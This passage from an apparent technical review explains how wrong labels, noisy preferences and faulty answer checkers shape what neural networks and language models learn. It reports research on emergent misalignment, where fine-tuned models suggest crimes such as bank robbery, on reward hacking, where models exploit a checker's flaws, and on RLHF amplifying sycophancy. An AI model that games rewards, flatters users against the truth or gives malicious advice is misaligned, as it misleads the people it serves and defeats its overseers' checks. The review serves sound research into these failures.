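This order can reverse. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that small networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones at the very start of training, both in arithmetic and with handwritten digits. They used the whole training set for every step, whereas most training uses small batches. They attribute the reversal to the larger push that a wrong label receives. So what a model learns first is not necessarily correct.

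Rare inputs are the most vulnerable to a wrong label, because the training set has few similar examples to counteract it. Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that rare inputs also make memorisation useful. Many collections have a "long tail" of rare kinds of example that together make up a substantial share of the data. If a rare kind of mole appears only once in the training set, the model has only that label to learn from. Memorising such labels makes the model more accurate overall because it does better on the rare kinds, but it also memorises the mistakes, since a lone mislabelled example can look just like a lone valid one.

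Arpit and colleagues found that certain training methods reduce a network's ability to fit random labels while barely lowering its accuracy on true ones. Feldman and Zhang, who argue that memorisation is useful, reply that even those networks memorised a significant fraction of the random labels. Their own experiment supports their argument. Removing the highly memorised third of ImageNet lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, modestly more than the 2.6 points lost by removing a random third.

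The claim that valid and mislabelled examples look alike can also be challenged. *APEX* (2026) cites evidence that networks learn the two kinds differently during training. More data also helps with an unusual but valid example, because similar examples would confirm its label, whereas a random labelling error has no pattern to learn.

Memorisation matters much less for handwritten digits, which vary little and come with thousands of examples of each kind. Rolnick and colleagues therefore had unusually favourable conditions for their digit experiments, in which networks withstood enormous amounts of random noise. Memorisation matters more when a digit is rare. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) describes 100 models trained on random subsets of a collection in which the digit 9 was rare. Including an example with a 9 in the training data reduced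 the model's loss on that example by 2.41 on average and by as much as 80.38.

### What remains beneath a memorised label

A model that gives wrong answers may still have learned the right rule. Liu and Lu tested this with addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained small networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums, with up to 80 per cent of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. The networks learned the wrong answers they had seen and were much less accurate on new sums.

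Inside the networks, however, the weights had formed regular waves, like those in a known exact solution to the problem. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit and discarded the rest. The reduced networks answered new sums almost perfectly, even after training with 80 per cent noise, so the original networks had learned the rule. The discarded part contained most of the memorised errors, which had obscured it.

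The noise was symmetric, and the correct answer was still by far the most common one available for learning the rule, at 20 per cent against about 0.7 per cent for each wrong answer. Liu and Lu also knew what the solution should look like. When they tried to separate the rule from the exceptions without that knowledge, accuracy improved much less, because the same units handled both.

Ketha and Ramaswamy found something similar in image networks trained on shuffled labels. They built a simple classifier from an inner layer's activity, using the same corrupted labels. On pictures of clothing, it was in the best case nearly three times as accurate as the network's own output. The label errors were again random. If people consistently mislabel one kind of example, there may be no correct rule to recover for that kind.

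Users see only the output, and there the damage can be considerable. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes tests on three language models trained to tell positive from negative reviews. The researchers reversed a random share of the training labels and measured accuracy on new reviews:

| Model | No labels reversed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
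| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30 per cent of the labels reversed than with none, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The fall at 40 per cent is too large to be chance. Most labels were still correct, so a model that averaged over similar reviews would have lost little accuracy. A model that copied the label of the single most similar review would score about 60 per cent, close to Qwen2's result. This suggests that Qwen2 memorised labels when it should have averaged them, although the study does not test that explanation directly.

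Spelling and grammar mistakes in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point. The wrong labels mainly disturbed the layers that hold task-specific information, and the models' distribution of attention over the words stayed fairly stable.

### One new text and its side effects

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) carried out the most direct test of how training on a single text affects a language model's other responses. They used the language model Gemini to write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "electrician" or "haggis". The texts ranged from plain facts through invented stories and false statements to scrambled words. They inserted each text, in a separate experiment, into a language model's ordinary training data and then checked how the model completed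 other sentences.

One text about hurricanes ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model began to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water, although nothing in the text was about skin or water. It described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

Sun and colleagues call this effect priming and measure it with a score:

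priming score = average of P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

The average covers a set of unrelated sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". A score of 1 means no change. Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even for a word that remains rare. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100. The researchers therefore also let the model write freely and confirmed that the keywords appeared more often.

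The researchers could predict the amount of priming before training. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword where it appeared in the new text. Priming was usually present when this probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little at higher probabilities. The pattern appeared in three families of models, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. When the researchers rewrote texts to make the keyword more probable, priming fell, which suggests that low probability is a cause of priming.

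This fits the training step, in which an unlikely label gives the largest push. But larger pushes do not fully explain the result, because priming should then grow together with the model's memory of the text itself, and it did so in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism.

In the main experiments, the same text filled one of the eight places in every batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. It therefore made up an eighth of the training data during that time, a far larger share than a single wrong label would normally have. A second test was closer to ordinary training because the text appeared only once in every K batches, with K between 1 and 50. The link between surprise and priming persisted in this test too. When the text appeared once in 20 batches, or one example in 160, three presentations were enough to produce the link.

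The spread was also limited, as a text about a colour had much less effect on sentences about countries or jobs. The threshold depends on how surprising a text is, not on whether it is true, so a surprising fact can cause priming while a plausible mistake may cause little. Many human errors are plausible, so this route is probably more important for odd mistakes than for common misconceptions, which can instead be reinforced because many people repeat them.

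### Slips and broken logic in worked solutions

When an example is a long answer, the effect of an error depends on whether later steps build on it. If someone adding 47 and 38 writes "7 + 8 = 16" but then correctly puts down the 5, carries the 1 and arrives at 85, the error affects only that one step. If they write "7 + 8 = 26", put down the 6 and carry the 2, every later step is wrong and they arrive at 96.

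In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) compared the two kinds of error by training a small language model on worked solutions to arithmetic problems. The model still learned addition perfectly when local errors corrupted 70 per cent of the digits in every solution, but failed at 90 per cent. When errors carried through the calculation, performance collapsed on all tasks once the probability of corrupting a newly computed number rose above one half, and harder tasks suffered well before that.

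A model may be able to make up for a local slip by using the other steps in the same solution, most of which still fit together. When an error carries through, the later steps agree with the mistake, so they may not help the model correct it. Models trained only on final answers had no other steps to use, and their accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples grew.

Real solutions are less tidy than arithmetic. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained the small model Gemma-2-2B on different solutions to competition mathematics problems. The solutions came from people or from a larger model:

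| Training solutions | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17% |
| Model-written, right final answer | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong final answer | 19% |
| Right final answer, with 25% replaced by wholly flawed solutions | 18% |
| The same, with 50% replaced | 14% |
| Wholly flawed solutions only | 8% |

Solutions with a wrong final answer were slightly more useful than correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues say this is because the text was closer to what the small model would itself have written, and because many of the solutions were mostly right. In a sample of ten, six contained only minor problems. Four of ten solutions with the right answer were fundamentally flawed, including one that counted some cases twice and reached the correct total by luck. Checking the final answer can therefore discard good reasoning and let bad reasoning through. Replacing a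 quarter of the good solutions with wholly flawed ones, which contained invented formulas and false intermediate results, lowered the score by five points.

### Wrong answers in one field and behaviour in others

An error sometimes spreads far beyond similar inputs. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

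Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on them. They then asked these models questions outside those fields and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more of these harmful answers than training on obviously wrong ones.

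They argue that a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including careless and malicious ones. Strengthening such a character reduces the loss by making the wrong answers more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. As evidence, they found an internal pattern of activity that normally accompanies speech by morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

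The share of the data that has to be wrong varies widely between experiments. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) did the same with GPT-4o in four fields in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical answers into general instruction data and tested the models' honesty. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), honest behaviour in their experiment fell by over 20 per cent when 1 per cent of the examples were bad.

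| Wrong material | Share that changed behaviour elsewhere | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | 25% | Wang and colleagues |
| Insecure code | 75% | Wang and colleagues |
| Health, legal or financial answers | More than 75% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Code | No effect at any share tested, up to 90% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Medical answers in general data | 1%, on a test of honesty | *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* |

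Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted, since a model can become less honest well before it recommends crimes such as bank robbery. Wang and colleagues also saw the internal pattern strengthen when only 5 per cent of the data was wrong, although the model's answers still looked normal. Ouyang and colleagues' results need particular caution because the researchers describe a dramatic loss of performance within the field at 10 to 25 per cent wrong data in their abstract, but call the effect insignificant in their results section.

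The effect may also be less stable than the first experiments suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, the corrected model seemed to resist further corruption. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared once the data was evened out. The paper suggests that both the corruption and its reversal may depend on superficial features of the text. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, which counts behaviour only if it appears on questions outside the training field, its content also comes from outside that field, and it does not simply reflect a loss of ability.

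Almost all of these experiments used wrong answers that a model had written on request. Honest human mistakes are usually rarer, milder and mixed with correct answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data and saw broad misalignment only in those that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

Some wrong answers also affect a model more than others. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence reduced the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55 per cent. Fine-tuning on only a random 5 per cent of the examples, about 300, was enough to produce the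 full effect. The most influential examples differed from one model to another, so no single list of dangerous errors holds for all models.

The experiments that most resemble an honest mistake train models on answers that are wrong but harmless. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the mildest level contained mostly correct solutions and the most extreme contained nonsense. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent with the mildest level to over 60 per cent with the most extreme. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers to open questions, but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in a multiple-choice test.

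Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this conflict causes the misalignment. They tested the idea with 12 recent events, teaching the model a false version of each in two ways. One set of texts came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The second set described a world in which the false version was true. For 11 of the 12 events, the second set caused less misalignment, and the model came closer to treating the false version as true. But the two sets could be distinguished by word counts alone, so their style may account for some of the difference.

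If the explanation is right, an error that contradicts what the model has already learned is more likely to disturb its behaviour in other fields. A misconception that the model already shares, or comes to accept, would do less damage elsewhere but would remain in the model as an ordinary wrong answer.

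## How wrong preferences distort a reward model

A chatbot learns human preferences through a reward model, so mistakes in those preferences first change the reward model's scores. Random mistakes mostly shrink the differences between scores. A bias that many raters share can make the reward model score a worse answer above a better one, and training the chatbot on those scores then makes that kind of answer more common.

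### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer to a prompt has a score, r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 1.39 gives 80 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

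Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the usual loss for training such a model:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If 80 of 100 raters choose A over B, the reward model's average loss is lowest when A's score is 1.39 higher than B's. The model's estimate of how much better an answer is therefore depends on how often people choose it. A single choice does not show whether the rater was certain or nearly indifferent. Some datasets record this with grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". When Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on such grades, the models predicted the strength of new preferences to within one grade about 85 per cent of the time.

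### Random flips

Suppose raters record the opposite of their real preference with probability e, whichever answers they are comparing. If p is the true probability that a person prefers A, a record in favour of A can arise in two ways. The rater prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and slips:

observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If 80% of people prefer one answer to another and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the preferred answer wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. It still wins most of them as long as the flip rate is below 50%. At 50%, each answer is equally likely to win, and above 50% the less popular answer wins more often.

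The gaps between answers shrink, and large gaps shrink the most:

| True preference for A | Observed, with e = 0.2 | True lead in score | Lead the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

An answer that almost everyone rejects therefore scores about as low as one that a fifth of people would have chosen if no labels had been flipped. This can bring a dangerous answer's score much closer to a mediocre one's, although the dangerous answer still ranks lower.

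Flips also increase the number of comparisons needed to establish the order with the same certainty, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. The factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4.

### Estimated noise in public datasets

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated how many labels are wrong in five public collections that developers use to train reward models:

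| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Examples | Share flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program built on Northcutt and colleagues' method for flagging suspicious labels. It flags a label when a model that did not train on that label predicts a different one with enough confidence. Northcutt and colleagues had people check the flags, but Pan and colleagues report the unchecked flags as their estimate.

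A flagged label was hard to predict, but the rater didn't necessarily make a mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer short answers, 40 per cent prefer long ones, and every rater reports honestly. A model that has learned the majority's preference will contradict up to 40 per cent of the labels, even though none of them is an error. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that preference data depend on subjective judgements.

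The way the examples were built probably matters too. The training portion of HH-RLHF contains about 160,800 pairs of answers. Pan and colleagues count twice as many examples, so they seem to have split each pair into one "good" and one "bad" answer. If a rater correctly picked the less bad of two poor answers, splitting the pair labels that answer "good", and the correct choice can look like a wrong label. SHP takes its preferences from Reddit votes, which also depend on when a comment appeared and how many people saw it. A rate near 50 per cent on a two-way label is about what a model would produce if it could hardly predict the votes.

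Using 0.39 as the error rate of HH-RLHF in the flip formula would therefore be a mistake. A developer who discarded every flagged example would lose honest minority preferences along with the errors. The estimates can also be too low, because if most raters make the same mistake, the checking model learns it and does not flag the labels that contain it.

### A bias that raters share

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with an answer that corrects it. Let q be the quality of each answer under the standard the raters are supposed to apply, and let b be the extra credit they give for agreement:

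P(agreeing answer preferred) = σ(q(agreeing) − q(correcting) + b)

The reward model fits these choices best by adding b to the score of every agreeing answer. Once b exceeds the correction's advantage in quality, the model scores the agreeing answer higher. If the correction is better by 1, unbiased raters choose it 73 per cent of the time. That falls to 62 per cent when b is 0.5 and 38 per cent when b is 1.5.

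Random flips at a rate of 0.2 would lower the 73 per cent to 64, close to the effect of the smaller bias, so the two problems can look alike when we measure only how often corrections win. Adding raters helps against random flips, but when raters share a bias, it only lets the reward model estimate b more precisely. The bias does the most damage where raters see the correction as only slightly better, for example because they cannot easily tell that the user is wrong.

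Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites evidence from Sharma and colleagues (2024) that raters contribute to it. People were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the study accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

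Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may prefer an answer because it is supportive and spares the user embarrassment, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and independent raters should reduce it. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

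Reward models can also give unearned credit for qualities other than agreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes how they come to overrate length, phrasing and style, which a chatbot can easily produce in quantity.

A bias could also come from the conditions under which people work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to stressful material may change which answers raters reward. They give each answer a score r(s) that depends on the rater's state, s, and average the resulting choices over the states in which people did the work:

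P(A preferred to B) = average over s of σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

If the states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects tend to average out like random noise. If one state is common for a long time and pushes judgements in one direction, its effect remains however many labels the developer collects. In an invented case, strained raters supply 30 per cent of the labels and give soothing answers extra credit of 1. A soothing answer then beats an equally good plain one 57 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores it about 0.28 higher.

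The formula and its consequences are theoretical, and no measurements yet show that such a shift occurs in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state five predictions and plan a pilot study, but acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and less from people who rank chatbot answers. Workers may move between the two jobs, and strain may carry over. Checking this would require records of what each rater had seen and how long they had worked, which public datasets usually lack.

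### How training enlarges the bias

A biased reward model does not by itself make a chatbot sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when a developer trains the chatbot against it. The standard goal is to obtain high rewards without moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, where training reaches this goal exactly, the result has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(βr) / Z

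Here r is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of optimisation, meaning how much the developer values reward relative to staying close to the starting model. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this account, training multiplies the probability of each answer the starting model could already give by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and it adds no new answers.

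Suppose 20 per cent of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and the reward model gives each of them 0.5 more than a correction. With an optimisation strength of 4, each agreeing answer gains a factor of exp(4 × 0.5), or 7.39. The new share is

(0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) = 0.65

so agreement rises from 20 to about 65 per cent. The reward model has not changed at all in the meantime. The same small advantage has a different effect at each strength:

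| Optimisation strength | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 8 | 93% |

In the invented case of strained raters, even the lead of 0.28 would raise the share of soothing answers from 20 to 43 per cent at a strength of 4.

Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that does not. Then

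change in the share of agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive when agreeing answers have a larger average weight exp(βr) than the others. A developer could in principle calculate it from the starting model's own answers and predict the direction of the change before training. In the example, dividing the covariance (1.02) by Z (2.28) gives the increase of 45 percentage points.

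For a yes-or-no property such as agreement, the change also contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the starting share. This factor is close to zero if the model almost never agrees with the false belief, so training shifts such a model much less than one that starts out undecided. With a starting share of 0.1 per cent, the same reward advantage and strength would raise agreement only to 0.7 per cent.

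When optimisation is weak, the condition becomes simpler still. Agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreement − average reward for correction)

At a strength of 0.1, this predicts a rise of 0.8 points in the example. The average gap is easy to measure, but it can predict the wrong direction of change when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives very large weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95 per cent of corrections score 0 and the other 5 per cent score 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at a strength of 1 its share rises from 20 to 26 per cent. At a strength of 3, however, its share falls to about 1 per cent, because the few corrections that score 3 receive most of the weight. Conversely, a reward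 model that favours corrections on average may still give a few flattering answers very high scores, and strong optimisation will make those answers more common.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the average gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create this gap. For each such pair, they compute the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, log(P/(1 − P)), and then average the results across pairs. If human choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the average gap in reward.

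Whether the average reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning, which can point the other way from the overall win rate. If nine tenths of agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win once in a thousand comparisons, agreement wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. Yet its average log-odds are −0.33, so the average reward favours correction. Counting wins can therefore mislead a developer about the bias. If the formula fits people's choices poorly, the reward follows raters' preferences less closely, and Shapira and colleagues can guarantee a reward gap only when the bias is large compared with the misfit.

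Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. This multiplies an answer's original probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Only an answer's rank matters, not the size of its lead. If every agreeing answer ranks above every correction, the user receives an agreeing answer whenever the sample contains one. If 20 per cent of the starting model's answers agree with the user, that happens 59 per cent of the time with 4 answers and 97 per cent of the time with 16, whether the lead is 0.5 or 0.005.

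Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong. In the example, the smallest penalty that prevents any increase in such agreement is 0.5, which cancels the reward advantage of agreeing. They prove that this penalty keeps the chatbot as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. But the developer needs a reliable way to tell that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

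### Agreement in real reward models

In the same paper, Shapira and colleagues measured how often actual reward models favour agreement. In each prompt, a user either added a hesitant wrong guess to a factual question or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences and with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

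Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so this is evidence of a bias towards agreement on many questions, but not of a general rule that agreement scores higher.

The next experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by applying best-of-N selection to a different chatbot. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after full training on preferences than before it.

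Selecting answers by a score favours whatever the score favours, so the first result is partly a check of the mathematics. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is more informative, but it has some weaknesses. The supportive answers may have sounded warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have rewarded that tone rather than the agreement. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Finally, the study measured finished reward models without comparing them with the labels used to train them, so the step from biased raters to biased scores rests on the theorem and on earlier evidence about preferences.

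The calculation also treats the raters' judgement as fixed, although a trained chatbot may become better at persuading them of false answers.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace preferences. They compare the final answer with a key or run a set of tests, but the key, the tests and the comparison can all be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes. One audit it cites found wrong reference solutions for 11 per cent of the tasks in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Another found that 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Most of these had been rejected because the checker did not recognise their language, format or notation.

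The effect of random mistakes follows the flip formula. If the checker gives the wrong verdict with probability e, the average reward is

e + (1 − 2e) × true reward

In the usual training method, the model writes several answers to each question, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. If false approvals and false rejections both occur at rate e, the constant e is added to every answer's expected reward, so it doesn't affect which answers are above average. The differences in expected reward between answers shrink to (1 − 2e) of their original size. If the two error rates differ, the remaining share is 1 minus their sum.

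Models can learn from surprisingly little of the signal. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even though the rewards were reversed on 40 per cent of training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9 per cent. With half the rewards reversed it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, when 40 per cent of the signal should have remained. The formula therefore describes the average push on a model but does not guarantee a stable result.

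Mistakes in the reward are far more dangerous when the model can trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly approved answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. When the word was rewarded only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because correct answers still brought more reward. In another study, an AI judge tended to approve answers that only began as if they were going to reason, and after training, 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

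This difference also explains why a bias towards agreement is worse than its size suggests. A chatbot can agree with almost any user, so it can earn the extra credit on almost any prompt, but it cannot cause a rater's random slip.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some experiments seem to show that correct rewards hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on MATH-500. They rewarded one version at random. They trained another on questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded only that answer. Both improved almost as much as a version rewarded for correct answers.

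The size of the gains depends on a disputed starting score. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4 per cent before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that this study and several similar ones had measured the untrained models incorrectly, and Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short summary of Shao and colleagues' paper, mentions 64.3 per cent as the alternative. The last column recalculates the gains from that score, assuming that the scores after training were right:

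| What earned a reward | Gain reported, in points | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A selected wrong answer | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 | −1.1 |

By this calculation, correct rewards produced more than twice the gain of random ones. Much of the remaining gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected way. Shao and colleagues themselves found the untrained model so sensitive to its instructions that even an irrelevant instruction could raise its score considerably.

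Under the flip formula, rewards set by coin toss should produce no systematic improvement, so any gain needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, a limit on how far each update may change the probability of an answer. They show that this limit can favour behaviour that is already common, even when rewards carry no information. Before training, the model wrote its reasoning as computer code in 65 per cent of answers, and these were right 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the others. After training with random or wrong rewards, it used code in more than 90 per cent of answers.

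That change cannot explain the whole reported gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65 to 90 per cent would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100 per cent would have added only 11.5.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training with newly generated calculations that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random or wrong ones produced small, unstable gains or none, and inverted ones made performance collapse. Shao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On a 2025 competition written after the model's training data ended, the rewards other than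 the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. However, it treated every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as one whose answer had leaked, which assumes part of what it set out to show.

Memorised tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random text fragments, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. The fragments contained no problem to solve, yet accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.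 The instruction apparently prompted a useful way of working that the model already had, and some of the random updates strengthened it.

This also qualifies Shao and colleagues' finding that random and wrong rewards rarely help models outside the Qwen family. The effect seems to depend on what the starting model can already do and what the prompt brings out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

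Wrong answer keys still do harm. Random rewards can strengthen an ability that a model already has from training on text, but they contain no information from which it could learn a new one. In a study that Gupta and Joshi recount, researchers replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Accuracy across five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10 per cent of the key and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of it. Methods that correct for random errors did not help, even with the true error rates. The full damage may be greater than measured, because 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

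Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. If one of those 44 also relied on an older test that the model had partly memorised, its scores may not have shown any harm the wrong rewards caused.

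## When a human correction is itself wrong

A human correction can itself be wrong. For example, a chatbot might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a user who believes the capital is Sydney might reply that the answer is wrong.

Developers choose which examples to label, regardless of how difficult they are for the model, but corrections exist only where someone objected to an answer. They therefore leave out every error that users failed to notice. A correction also contradicts an answer the model has just given, often with high confidence, and training changes the model's parameters especially strongly when the model assigned the new label a low probability. Yet developers tend to treat corrections as authoritative, because the person saw the model's answer and still disagreed.

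The share of objections that are mistaken depends partly on how good the model is. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, f the share of right answers to which users object, and d the share of wrong answers to which they object. Then

share of objections that are mistaken = a·f / (a·f + (1 − a)·d)

In an invented case, users object to half of all wrong answers and to 5 per cent of right ones:

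| Model's accuracy | Justified objections per 10,000 answers | Mistaken objections | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 29% |
| 95% | 250 | 475 | 66% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 91% |

The users are equally careful in every row, but as the model improves, most of their objections become mistaken. In practice, the rates at which they object to right and wrong answers would change too. A very accurate model's errors are probably harder to spot, which would raise the mistaken share further, while good explanations might discourage people from objecting to right answers, which would lower it.

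### Edits, ratings, objections and saved instructions

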